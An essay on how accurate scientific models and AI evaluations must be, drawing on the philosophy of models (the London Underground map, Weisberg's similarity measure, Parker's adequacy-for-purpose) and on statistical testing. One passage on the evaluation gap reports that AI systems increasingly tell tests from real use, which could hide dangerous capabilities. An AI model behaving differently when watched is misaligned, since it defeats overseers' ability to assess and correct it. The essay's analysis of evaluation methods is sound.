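# How accurate a model or an AI evaluation must be, and how its use sets the standard

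## What it means for a model or a test to be accurate enough

Philosophers of science use the word "model" for something that people study to learn about something else, called the model's target. A model can be a set of equations, a computer simulation, or a physical object such as a miniature hull in a towing tank. No model matches its target in every respect and most do not need to, so anyone who relies on one has to decide how accurate it must be. Many philosophers hold that the answer depends on what the model is for.

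The same question applies to tests of artificial intelligence. Before releasing an AI system, developers test it and use the results to judge how it will behave once people start using it. The test serves as a model, and the system's behaviour in use is its target. Because AI developers also call the trained system a "model", it is clearer to keep that word for whatever represents the target and to call the thing being tested an "AI system".

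### A metro map as a model

*Scientific Representation* (Nguyen and Frigg, 2022) begins with a shipbuilder who has to choose an engine for an ocean liner. A wrong guess would be expensive, so the shipbuilder tows a scaled-down hull through a tank, measures the resistance, and converts the result into a claim about the full-sized ship at sea. The conversion requires knowledge of fluid mechanics and some care with scale. Philosophers use the term "surrogative reasoning" for learning about one thing by examining another that stands in for it.

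Contessa (2007), in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, compares the map of the London Underground with the Underground's logo. Both stand for the network, but only the map lets passengers work out how to travel from Holborn to Finsbury Park. The map can serve as a model because people can use it to draw conclusions about the network.

The London Underground map is deliberately and badly distorted. Henry Beck, a technical draughtsman, drew the original in 1931. According to the journal editorial *When Topology Trumped Topography*, he straightened the lines and limited their changes of direction to 45 and 90 degrees, sacrificing geographical accuracy to make the connections clear. *Mind the Map!* (Guo, 2010), a study of how transit maps affect travel, reports that the lines between Paddington and Notting Hill Gate run east to west on the map but north to south on the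 ground, and that the map as a whole captures only about 4% of the variation in the real spatial relationships. Passengers still reach their stations because the map correctly shows what they need to know: which line to board, where to change and where to get off.

Beck's straight lines are an example of idealisation, a deliberate distortion that makes a model simpler or brings out the features that matter. The physics student's pendulum, which hangs from a massless string, is another. People who know how to use such a model understand that real strings have mass.

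A model can also contain plain errors and still be useful. Contessa imagines someone using a 1930s London Underground map today. The map misrepresents the current network because it shows no direct connection between Euston and Oxford Circus, which the Victoria line now links. It is still a map of that network, since a map must represent something to misrepresent it. A passenger who remembers that some lines did not exist in the 1930s can still use it for many journeys.

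A perfect copy would not be the ideal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) notes that Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both made fun of cartographers who produced a map as large as the country, which people then abandoned.

### Three things inside the word "accurate"

People call a model accurate or inaccurate as though there were one thing to check. The metro map shows that there are three.

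Someone has to decide which features to compare. For the metro map, these are the lines, the order of the stations and the places to change, but not distances or compass directions. Contessa treats the current map as completely faithful because every conclusion that its conventions allow a passenger to draw is true, and they allow none about how far apart the stations are.

Accuracy also depends on how closely the model matches its target on each chosen feature. A model can match closely on one feature and poorly on another. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which gets the orbits wrong but still gives, to some degree, the planets' apparent positions in the night sky.

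How accurate a model must be depends on its use, so measuring the model against its target cannot by itself show whether it is accurate enough. Nguyen and Frigg point out that an architect's model whose measurements are correct to within 5 millimetres is extremely accurate, but a model of a molecule with the same error is a disaster.

A model that is accurate enough for one purpose may not be accurate enough for another. The Independent's *Great Works* article on Beck's tube map calls it a model of order for planning tube journeys, but warns that it can badly mislead people about true distances or walking routes. Beck gave up the features that matter to pedestrians.

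Users do not always respect the limits of a model. Guo analysed 18,894 Underground trips from surveys that ran between 1998 and 2005, and found that a route's length on the printed map had about twice as much influence on passengers' choices as its actual travel time. Among people who rode at least five days a week, the ratio was still about 1.7. The surveys recorded only the route taken, so these figures depend on Guo's reconstruction of the alternatives open to each passenger. London's map is also unusually famous, so other maps may have less influence. Still, the result suggests that a map's limited scope does not always protect its readers. Even if the map is not meant to show distance, passengers judge distance from it and sometimes take the slower route. Readers of a test score can make the same mistake by drawing conclusions about things the test did not cover.

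### Evaluations, benchmarks and deployment

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so testers can compare systems. Some evaluations have no fixed tasks. In red-teaming, for example, testers look for ways to make a system misbehave and adapt their attacks as they go. Deployment is the use of a system outside tests, whether by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff.

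The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes in its glossary that benchmark tasks are "often designed to represent real-world usage". A benchmark designed this way is a model in the philosophers' sense, with real-world usage as its target. A set of programming exercises stands in for the work programmers will give the system, much as the hull in the tank stands in for the liner.

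Developers need evaluations as a stand-in for public use because they must decide whether to release a system before public use can show whether the decision was right. Companies and governments therefore base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A developer can reduce the problem by releasing in stages, or by keeping the system on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and restrict access. But even the first stage is a deployment that somebody has to approve based on tests. Developers also cannot recall open-weight systems after release, because anyone can download the trained parameters.

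Test results may not predict how well a system performs in practice. People use general-purpose systems in new domains and for tasks that no tester thought of. Test conditions also differ from real use to varying degrees. A system that excels at self-contained problems may struggle with an unfamiliar interface or fail to recover from a small mistake halfway through a long job.

### A good enough system and a good enough test

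People often confuse whether an AI system is good enough for a job with whether the evaluation is good enough to determine this. A system may be fit for its job even though the only available test is too short or too unrealistic to show it. An evaluation can also succeed by showing that a system is unfit, as when a careful, realistic test establishes this beyond reasonable doubt.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes standards for the evidence that organisations gather about their AI systems. It uses "evaluability" to mean whether there is enough evidence to support a decision about a system's safety, fairness or reliability. An evaluable system may still be unsafe, unfair or unreliable.

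In 2025, several developers released new systems with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Their tests had not shown that the systems were dangerous, but had not settled the question either. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that even when a red team finds no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when the testers have little access or few resources.

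A test, too, can be called good or valid only for a particular use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators of deployed systems should start from the claim or decision the evaluation is meant to support, but often start from whatever data they have. In its example, a measure that an operator collects while a system is running may be very good at revealing failures but give no basis for ranking two systems against each other.

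The philosophy of models is mainly relevant to the question about the test. In practice, that question also comes first, because a verdict on the system can be no more reliable than the evidence for it.

### Tolerance and required confidence

Two terms make "good enough" more exact. The tolerance is the largest error acceptable for a given purpose. The required confidence is how sure users must be that the error is within the tolerance before they rely on the model.

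Suppose a company wants an AI system to sort incoming letters by department, and the system is accurate enough if it misfiles no more than 5% of them. In a trial on 100 past letters it misfiles 2, an estimated error rate of 2%. The rate in daily use may be higher, and the company would regret adopting the system if it exceeded the estimate by more than 3 percentage points. The test therefore has a tolerance of 3 points for underestimating the error rate. A true rate below the estimate would only benefit the company.

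Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the system is within the 5% limit. Then a system that misfiles exactly 5% of letters in the long run must have less than a 5% chance of doing as well as this one did. The trial of 100 letters doesn't meet that standard, because a system at the limit would make 2 mistakes or fewer about 12% of the time by luck alone. If the company tries 500 letters and finds 10 mistakes, the estimate is still 2%, but a system at the limit would do that well less than once in a thousand trials, so the longer test is good enough.

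Now suppose the AI system, the test and its result stay the same, but the company accepts up to 10% misfiled letters. The tolerance grows to 8 points, and the original 100 letters are enough, because a system that misfiles 10% would make so few mistakes only about 0.2% of the time.

These calculations account only for chance variation, and they assume that the letters in the trial resemble the letters that will arrive. If the trial letters were all typed and half the new ones are handwritten, testing another thousand typed letters would make the estimate more precise, but it would not better predict accuracy on the letters the company receives.

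### What remains in dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can judge accuracy apart from purpose. Nguyen and Frigg say that accuracy depends on the context and the user's aims, so the same model may be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. Contessa defines faithful representation by reference to a user and how that user interprets the model, but not to what the user wants. By that definition the 1930s map is only partly faithful to today's network, however well it serves an experienced passenger. Other accounts tie accuracy to likeness between model and target, while the philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed assessing models by their adequacy for a purpose. Some of this disagreement is about words, since a passenger could use the old map in the same way whether we call it inaccurate but useful or accurate enough for the trip. But the disagreement is not only about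 words, because nobody can measure a mismatch before deciding which features to measure, and it is hard to see where that decision would come from if not from some purpose.

A second dispute is over whether testers should weigh the consequences of error. The company in the example wanted 95% confidence, a figure that did not come from the data. Most people would ask for more if the letters were hospital referrals. One view is that testers should report their estimate and its uncertainty, and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences. Others reply that testers have to weigh them too, because they decide when to stop testing and what to count as a failure, and a sensible choice on either point depends on how bad a mistake would be. The dispute matters in practice for AI because the *International AI Safety Report* finds no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's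 decision that a level of risk is acceptable.

The same report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Better sampling and more realistic tasks might narrow the gap. But the report also finds that AI systems have more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected until after release. A ship's hull in a test tank cannot make that distinction. If a system behaves differently under test, a longer test of the same kind may only give a more precise estimate of its test behavior.

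## Accuracy as likeness in chosen respects and degrees

A standard for models could ignore purpose and count a model as more accurate the closer it comes to a complete and exact copy of its target. In *Getting Serious About Similarity*, Weisberg (2012) calls modelling that aims at such a copy "hyperaccurate". He treats this as one aim among several, but it could also be the standard for every model.

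### The case for a perfect model

The ideal of a complete and exact model is better than the jokes about country-sized maps suggest, because one standard would serve every user. A model of London that met it would help Underground passengers, pedestrians, and people with questions nobody has thought of yet.

Measuring accuracy against a perfect copy would also stop people from lowering the standard after a model fails. If accuracy depends on purpose, they can look for a narrower purpose at which the model succeeds. A forecaster who predicts a drizzle before a flood can claim that the forecast was only meant to show whether it would rain. Compared with a perfect copy, the forecast is still wrong about how much rain fell. Nobody has to build the copy, as long as people can tell which of two models is closer to it.

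The philosopher Paul Teller attacked the ideal of a perfect model in *Twilight of the Perfect Model Model* (2001). Perfect models are hard to build, and sometimes there is no exact value for them to match. Catherine Elgin, in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), retells an example from Teller's later work about the speed of sound in dry air. The speed depends on the temperature, the pressure and the mix of gases, which all vary slightly from place to place in any real body of air, so there is no single exact speed. An exact figure is true only of an idealised body of air with the same conditions throughout, though a range of speeds could be true of the real air.

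Temperature and pressure are averages over many molecules, and at a small enough scale they no longer have definite values. A defender of the ideal might still ask for a finer model that gives the speed at every point, but that model would have to represent each molecule individually and would no longer be a model of the speed of sound.

The claim that people can tell which of two models is closer to perfection is also doubtful. A street map of London gets the distances right but leaves out where passengers can change trains, while the Underground map does the reverse. A perfect copy would have both features, so it gives no reason to prefer one map to the other. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each feature matters.

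In *Provisional knowledge* (2009), Teller proposed that knowledge itself should be held to a standard short of perfect precision. He compared it to maps and pictures, where the accuracy people ask for already varies with context and interest.

### Goodman's objection and Giere's reply

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, proposed a more modest standard in 1988. *Holistic Modeling*, a paper on how scientists judge models, quotes his view that a scientific hypothesis is a claim that a real system is "similar to a designated model in indicated respects and degrees". The shipbuilder with a hull in a towing tank can claim that its shape matches the liner's to within a small error, without claiming anything about the liner's paint or crew.

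Giere needed the word "indicated" because of an objection by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A red square matches a green square in shape and a red circle in colour, and nothing about the three objects settles which pair is more alike. Any two things are alike in some respect, so saying that a model resembles its target tells us almost nothing until someone names the respects.

People's judgements of likeness shift with context. *Context-Dependent Similarity* (2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, more people chose Sweden than Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary. The different sets of countries made different features stand out, probably political alliance in the first case and geography in the second.

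Giere answered Goodman by saying that the users of a model choose the respects in which it should be like its target. His later work treats representing as something people do, with a scientist using a model to represent part of the world for some purpose. Nguyen and Frigg point out that, on this view, a model becomes a representation because the user decides to use it as one, and likeness only determines how good a representation it is. That is why the 1930s Underground map can still represent today's network. Toon (2012) agrees that bringing in the users is promising, but argues that Giere did not capture what scientists do when they represent something with a model.

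The reply answers Goodman, but it lets whoever picks the respects choose those in which the model happens to do well. The perfect model was attractive as a standard because it prevented this. How much this matters depends on whether a choice of respects can be mistaken, and Giere gave little guidance on how to choose them.

### Weisberg's measure

Michael Weisberg tried to supply the missing detail by adapting a formula that Tversky had devised for everyday judgements of likeness. Earlier psychologists had treated likeness as distance, so that two colours, for example, were similar if they were close together in a space of lightness, hue and saturation. Tversky objected that some features have no numerical scale, and that likeness can depend on the direction of comparison. His subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He therefore listed the features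 of two things, added up those they shared, and subtracted those that only one of them had. Because he could give different weights to each thing's unshared features, the result could change when the comparison was reversed.

Weisberg applied this to models such as the economist Thomas Schelling's chessboard model of segregation. Dimes and nickels stood for two racial groups, and the squares for places to live. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square. Starting from a random layout, the coins ended up in segregated clusters, although the rule never required most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. Weisberg asks how such a model relates to a real city like Philadelphia.

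He divides the features into attributes, which are states and patterns such as clusters, and mechanisms, which are the rules that produce them, such as the rule for moving. His full measure of the similarity between a model *m* and its target *t*, which *Holistic Modeling* reproduces from his 2013 book, is:

$$S(m,t)=\frac{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)}{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)+\alpha f(M_a-T_a)+\beta f(M_m-T_m)+\gamma f(T_a-M_a)+\delta f(T_m-M_m)}$$

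*M* and *T* are the sets of features of the model and the target, and the subscripts *a* and *m* mark attributes and mechanisms. *M* ∩ *T* contains the features they share, *M* − *T* those only the model has, and *T* − *M* those only the target has. The function *f* gives the total importance of a set of features. The Greek letters are coefficients that set how much each kind of match or mismatch counts.

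The measure divides the weight of the shared features by the weight of all the features, shared and unshared. It runs from 0, when the model and target share none of the listed features, to 1, when they share all of them. A model scores lower both for leaving out a feature of the target and for adding one the target lacks.

### How a change of weights reverses the order

Imagine a city and two models of it. The movement model works like Schelling's. The trend model takes the population of each district from past censuses and extends it by a fixed rule. Suppose that five features are on the list:

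| Feature | City | Movement model | Trend model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the same group live in clusters (attribute) | yes | yes | yes |
| The clusters are in particular, known districts (attribute) | yes | no | yes |
| People move when too few neighbours are of their group (mechanism) | yes | yes | no |
| The streets form a perfect grid (attribute) | no | yes | no |
| Each district follows its past trend by a fixed rule (mechanism) | no | no | yes |

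If every feature has a weight of 1 and all the coefficients are equal, the models tie. Each shares two features with the city, misses one and adds one, so each scores 2/4, or 0.5.

A planner who is deciding where to put services for each community cares most about the districts, so she gives that feature a weight of 3. The features the trend model shares with the city now have a combined weight of 4 out of 6, so it scores 0.67. The movement model scores 2/6, or 0.33. A sociologist who wants to know why the city is segregated instead gives the weight of 3 to the reason people move. The movement model then scores 0.67 and the trend model 0.33. The planner and the sociologist agree on every row of the table but disagree about which model is more like the city.

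The coefficients can also reverse the order, even if every feature keeps a weight of 1. Weisberg describes "how-possibly" modelling, in which a theorist only wants to show that some plausible mechanism could produce the observed pattern. His formula for this leaves out mechanisms and divides the shared attributes by the shared attributes plus those the model adds. The trend model then scores 1 and the movement model 0.5. For a theorist who wants to isolate the mechanism, he divides the shared mechanisms by the shared mechanisms plus everything the model adds. The movement model still scores 0.5, but the trend model falls to 0.

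A score from the how-possibly formula can also easily mislead, because the formula has no penalty for attributes that the model misses. A model that reproduced one attribute and added no false ones would score a perfect 1. Weisberg partly guards against this by also asking for a large number of shared attributes, but the formula does not enforce that condition.

### The San Francisco Bay model

In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, partly to test a plan to dam it. The model, which Weisberg discusses in *Simulation and Similarity*, is one-thousandth of the bay's length and width but one-hundredth of its depth, so its slopes are ten times too steep.

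The engineers distorted the model's shape so that its water would move realistically. Much of the bay is only a few metres deep, so at one-thousandth of the depth the water there would have been a few millimetres deep, and surface tension and friction would have dominated its movement. Making the model deeper solved that problem but let the water flow too easily, so the engineers set copper strips into the bed to slow it down. They adjusted the model until its tides and currents matched measurements from the real bay. Model time also has to be converted to real time. The water moves at about a tenth of its real speed over a thousandth of the distance, so a day's tides pass in about 15 minutes.

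Weisberg's measure can account for some of this. If the list of features includes the tides and gives them a large weight, the model scores well despite its steep slopes. If the engineers took out the copper strips, the model's tides would be inaccurate and its score would fall.

But the tides can serve this purpose only where someone has measured them. The engineers also wanted to know what would happen if someone dammed the bay. They had no dammed bay to compare with the model, so they had to rely on the model's parts and how those parts worked together. On a list that covers only the parts, the copper strips count as a false addition because the bay has none. Removing them would therefore raise the model's score, even though the model would no longer work.

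The strips and the extra depth are each wrong alone but roughly right together. Weisberg's function *f* could in principle assign a weight to the combination, but he restricts it to adding up the weights of single features because he doubts that scientists could state a weight for every combination. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the measure work less well for models whose errors are meant to cancel out.

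### What it means to share a feature

The table for the imaginary city contains only "yes" and "no". Real comparisons rarely give such clear answers. *Getting Serious about Shared Features* (Khosrowi 2018) argues that Weisberg never properly explains when a model and its target share a feature.

If a model and its target share a feature only when it is identical in both, hardly any model shares much with its target, since measured and estimated values are almost always slightly off. Nguyen and Frigg mention a red phone box and a red London bus that are alike in colour without being the same shade, and this likeness would not count under such a strict requirement. Someone could define the shared feature as "within 0.1 of the true value", but Khosrowi reports Wendy Parker's complaint that this is an odd way to describe a feature.

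It seems more sensible to count a feature as shared when the two values are close enough, and Weisberg himself accepts such a threshold, but someone has to set it. For a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, physics can show roughly how exact the model's shape must be to predict the angle at which the real wing will stall. Khosrowi contrasts this with simulations of financial markets, whose traders have learning speeds and attitudes to risk. No theory shows how closely a simulated trader's learning speed must match a real one's before the simulation can predict prices. Anyone who knew that would already understand much of what the simulation is supposed to explain. The thresholds also depend on one another, since an exact learning speed is of little use if the traders' attitude to risk is unrealistic.

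Approximations can also be close in different ways. Elgin notes that some are slightly wrong in every case, while others are right in nearly every case and badly wrong in a few. Still others are wrong about each individual but right about the total, as when economists treat car buyers as perfectly rational because their quirks cancel out. A user may be able to tolerate small errors everywhere but not a few large ones, and a tick in a table doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

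Some features have no numerical scale. Khosrowi's example is a T-shaped junction between strands of DNA, which a model can only resemble more or less closely. But Weisberg explains similarity in terms of shared features, so his explanation is circular if sharing a feature means having a similar one.

According to Khosrowi, Teller's 2001 paper drew a more sweeping conclusion, that no general analysis of similarity between models and targets is possible because only the details of a particular case can show what counts as relevant and close enough. Khosrowi agrees with Teller about how varied modelling is but finds this conclusion unsatisfying, since there can be something general to say even if the details matter. Khosrowi proposes keeping the idea of weighted, shared features but letting "shared" mean identical for some kinds of feature and numerically close or more loosely similar for others.

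Teller seems to be right that no formula can supply the thresholds. Aerodynamics supplies one for the wind tunnel, but there is none for the market simulation. The formula is still useful because it helps people see what they disagree about. Without it, the planner and the sociologist might argue about which model is "more realistic" and never notice that they agree on all the facts.

### Falsehoods worth keeping

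So far, a distortion has been at best a drawback worth accepting. Elgin goes further, arguing that scientists should leave out some features of the target because including them would hide what the model is meant to show.

Her example is the behaviour of gases. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature, and leaves out the attraction between molecules. The virial equation accounts for that attraction with a series of extra terms, and scientists can make it as precise as they like by adding more. Yet they have kept the simpler law, because at low pressure the extra terms change almost nothing and will leave a reader wondering what they are for. The simple law's success also shows that attraction between molecules hardly matters under those conditions, which the longer equation would obscure.

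Elgin also describes a model of water dripping from a tap. Near the moment a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a line with no width and ignore gravity. This lets them solve otherwise intractable equations and explains why drops of very different liquids have the same shape as they break. A full account of each liquid would include details that make this common pattern hard to see.

One objection is that these distortions help only because human minds are limited. Elgin replies that nobody calls calculus a crutch, although it also lets people reason in ways they otherwise couldn't. The philosopher Michael Strevens takes the more cautious position that the distortions are harmless because they make no difference to the result. Weisberg's measure can accommodate this view, since a user can give such features a weight of zero, but it doesn't allow a falsehood to raise the score.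 Nguyen and Frigg count this against similarity views in general, because such views treat every idealisation as a misrepresentation and so have trouble explaining how idealisations help.

This objection seems weaker on inspection. The drop model is valued because it matches the shape of real drops at the breaking point. Treating the water as a line is a way to derive that shape, and we need not call the line itself accurate. Elgin's examples do show that the most accurate model available is not always the best one to use, which further weakens the perfect-model ideal. But they mainly concern understanding. An engineer who needs the pressure in a tank of highly compressed gas should use the extra terms, however much they complicate the equation.

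### Where the weights and the cut-off come from

Ideally, Weisberg says, the weights in his formula come from established theory about which features matter most. Where theory is thin, as in much of biology and social science, he expects reasonable people to disagree. A scientific community usually shares a rough, unwritten sense of what matters, and people spell out their weights only when anomalies pile up or when different groups judge the same model very differently.

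He does hold that a choice of weights can be wrong, because once someone has a goal, which features help to achieve it is partly a factual question. The planner would be wrong to give the districts no weight, since she needs to know where people will live. This limits the weights people can choose for a given goal, but it only partly answers the worry about convenient choices, because they can still choose a convenient goal.

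Equal weights are no more neutral than the others. Suppose the city has ten districts, and someone replaces the single row about where the clusters are with ten rows, one for each district. Every row still has a weight of 1, and nobody has learned anything new about the city. But the two models, which were tied before, now score 11/13, or 0.85, for the trend model and 2/13, or 0.15, for the movement model. Weisberg accepts that people have to divide the model and the target into features before they can compare them, and that there is no context-free way to do this.

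The formula also leaves open how high a score has to be. *Holistic Modeling* describes a made-up case in which a simple model of how the number of copies of a gene affects enzyme production scores 0.85. The paper suggests that scientists who followed Weisberg could call the model good enough because 0.85 is very near 1. But the formula gives no reason to accept a score of 0.85 and reject one of 0.75.

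Scientists do use cut-offs elsewhere. The same paper describes a model of how leaves exchange gases, which relates five measured quantities, including the nitrogen in a leaf and its rate of photosynthesis. The researchers compared the whole pattern of variation the model predicted with the one they observed, and calculated a probability of 0.45 that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least that large if the model were correct. By a common convention, biologists reject a model when this probability falls below 0.05, so this one passed. The paper uses the case to argue that scientists judge a model as a whole and not feature by feature. But the convention is a limited standard of accuracy, because with measurements from only a few leaves, a badly wrong model could also pass for lack of evidence against it.

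A cut-off for the total score would have another weakness, because strength in one feature can make up for failure in another. An Underground map could have every line and station right, score close to 1, and still show a change between two lines that do not meet. This is a small flaw for most passengers, but it makes the map too inaccurate for someone who has to change there to catch the last train home. Raising the required score from 0.95 to 0.98 would not necessarily rule the map out. That passenger needs a limit on the error in one particular feature, and the limit depends on the journey and on whether there will be anyone at the station to ask.

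## Adequacy for a purpose in a context of use

Whether a map is good enough for the passenger catching the last train home also depends on how well she can read it. In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) includes users and their circumstances in the standard. She asks whether particular people, using a model in a particular way and particular circumstances, will achieve their purpose.

### What a match with data can confirm

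In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz criticised calling computer simulations "verified" or "validated", because a simulation that has matched past observations may not match future ones. They preferred to say that a match "confirms" a model, and warned that this support is always partial.

Parker thinks that even this wording can mislead. Scientists usually know from the outset that some of a model's assumptions are false, because they simplified it on purpose, so it makes little sense to test whether the model as a whole is true. Talk of confirming a model can also do harm, because someone who hears that past temperatures have confirmed a climate model may then trust its figures for rainfall. Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, had already argued that a match with data might instead confirm only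 that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She argued that this change, which she admitted may sound trivial, makes climate models considerably harder to evaluate.

She uses "purpose" to mean a goal, such as predicting how hurricanes develop or finding where a contaminant entered a river. People often state their goals too loosely to test. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024), say that a full statement of a goal names the kind of reasoning the model should help with, the accuracy it needs and the range of targets it covers.

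They also describe a model that is badly wrong for one purpose and good for another. It treats the Earth as a plain sphere that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat. When the energy coming in equals the energy going out, the temperature in kelvins is:

$$T=\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)S_0}{4\sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

*S*₀ is the power of the sunlight that reaches each square metre facing the Sun (1,368 watts), *α* is the fraction that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), and *σ* is the physical constant that links an object's temperature to the heat it gives off. The model gives a temperature of about 255 K, or −18°C. The Earth's real average is about 15°C, so the model is too inaccurate to predict it. But it does explain why the Earth doesn't heat up forever. As the planet warms, it gives off more heat, until that heat matches the sunlight it absorbs.

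Adding one coefficient, for how much less heat the Earth radiates than a perfect radiator would, brings the calculated temperature to about 14°C. This makes the temperature far more accurate without improving the model's explanation of the energy balance.

### Success once and success as a rule

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the first, a model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. She imagines a climate scientist who uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and who correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same scientist would usually get similar questions wrong.

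One success is not enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a model regularly. Parker's other definition therefore covers a context of use, which consists of a type of user, a method and a range of circumstances. A model is adequate for a purpose in a context of use if and only if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose.

Her main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The developers want it to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will exceed set hazardous levels during the next 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a fixed method. They work in normal circumstances, with power for the computers and a climate like today's. If the model is adequate in this context, the forecasters' predictions will very probably be right each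 time. Real surge forecasts may give probabilities, but Parker keeps to yes-or-no predictions because experts dispute how to score probabilistic ones.

The definition is about what would happen if people used the model, so a model can be adequate in a context where nobody ever uses it. Scientists can therefore ask whether the surge model is adequate in practice, as the forecasters use it, or in principle, with ideal users and methods in favourable conditions. A model that works well for its developers might still fail in a busy forecasting office.

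Parker doubts that luck could make a model adequate across a whole context, unless the context covers only a few occasions. If forecasters succeed with the surge model in storm after storm, part of the reason is probably that it represents the physical processes behind the surge accurately enough.

### Putting a number on "very likely"

Parker does not say how likely success has to be. In a footnote she allows the required probability to vary, depending for example on how important the purpose is. Two people might therefore agree on every fact about the surge model, including that its predictions are right 95% of the time, and still disagree about whether it is adequate because one requires 90% and the other 99%.

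The required success rate also affects how much testing evaluators need. If the model makes no mistakes in the test, they need 29 forecasts to be 95% confident, like the company that sorts letters, that its success rate is at least 90%. They need 59 forecasts for a rate of 95% and 299 for 99%. These numbers assume that one forecast's success does not affect the next.

A single success rate can also be misleading. If the surge passes the hazardous level in only 5 of every 100 forecast periods, a model that always predicts safety is right 95% of the time but never warns anyone. The purpose therefore requires separate limits on missed hazardous surges and false alarms, and both limits depend partly on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

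### Degrees of fitness

Adequacy is all or nothing, which suits a purpose like finding the source of a contaminant. Other purposes can be achieved to different degrees. Parker's example is increasing what high school students in Illinois know about world geography, where a small gain counts as success but a larger one is better. For such purposes she defines fitness, which comes in degrees. Evaluators rank the possible achievements from the smallest acceptable to the largest they want, and a model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranking achievement.

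Suppose teachers rank gains of 5, 10 and 20 points on a geography test, and take "very likely" to mean in at least 90% of classes. A globe raises results by at least 5 points in 95% of classes, but rarely by 10. A computer program raises them by 20 points in 80% of classes and doesn't raise them in the rest. The program's average gain is 16 points, far more than the globe's, but by Parker's definition only the globe is fit for the purpose at all, because the program raises results in fewer than 90% of classes.

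Some teachers would reasonably prefer the program. They can still use the definition, but they should state their purpose as a high average gain over many classes. The program might be the better model for that different goal.

Fitness also avoids the weakness in Weisberg's similarity score illustrated by the example of the last-train passenger, because Parker ranks what users achieve with a model rather than adding up the features the model gets right.

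### Accurate models that fail

According to Parker, a model has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal jointly, as a solution has to fit every part of a problem. If one of the five changes, the model may no longer be adequate, even if it matches its target as closely as before.

In one of her cases, a set of equations is very accurate but too complex for its users to see the explanation in it. In another, a delicate physical model for teaching stops working when the room vibrates. She also describes a computer model with a simplification that magnifies common errors in the measurements each prediction starts from. The same model might predict well if its users had a better way of estimating those starting conditions, so in this case which simplifications are acceptable depends partly on the users' method.

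Parker's recurring example is a 2014 study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who evaluated a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of this century. The model had to give sufficiently accurate results about floods and droughts and run fast enough to test many policies within a five-year programme. The researchers also wanted to explore the options with stakeholders, so they valued being able to see how the model worked and to adapt it. A more detailed model that took weeks per run might have represented the delta more accurately but been too slow for the programme.

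Very different models can also solve the same problem. To find out whether a new drug relieves symptoms better than an existing drug, one scientist might test it on animals while another simulates how its molecules bind. Both models could be adequate even though they share almost no features, so a checklist based on one could wrongly rule out the other.

The same reasoning applies to data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, discuss a rain gauge whose catch depends on the wind as well as the rain. One meteorologist corrects the reading for wind to estimate the rainfall better, while another, who already knows the rainfall, uses the same reading to estimate the wind. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, discusses a NASA record of global temperature since 1880. The uncertainty ranges of many years overlap, so researchers cannot use the record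 to rank every year from hottest to coldest. But the ranges for 2000 and 2015 are far apart, so the record may well be good enough to show that 2015 was hotter.

People who produce data or models often do not control what others use them for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this can make adequacy for a purpose a poor way to evaluate data. Winsberg (2025) describes a similar problem with climate models. Research funders increasingly require climate projections in fields such as health and fisheries, so researchers apply models designed for global, long-term analysis to regional, short-term questions.

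### Direct and indirect tests

Evaluators can sometimes reject a model just from how it was built. Some climate models, for example, include an ocean with no internal movement, so evaluators know without running them that they cannot show how currents will change as greenhouse gases build up. Favourable evidence from a model's construction is usually weaker. If a species of mouse shares the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, scientists have some reason to expect that tests on it will show whether a drug works in people, but they still have to check whether this is true.

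Engineers can also test a model's components. They sometimes set the limits on error in advance, for example by requiring a component's results to stay within 5% of the measured values.

A direct test tries the model on a sample of the uses that evaluators care about. For example, they can check whether a model predicts a wind farm's output accurately enough by comparing a series of its predictions with what the turbines produced. The result means more if the sample is large and typical. A month of steady wind might be too easy a test. Weather models suit direct testing because, as Winsberg and Harvard point out, forecasters soon see what the weather did. Over many forecasts, they can measure the average error, whether the errors lean in one direction, and whether it rains on about 70% of the days to which the model gave a 70% chance of rain.

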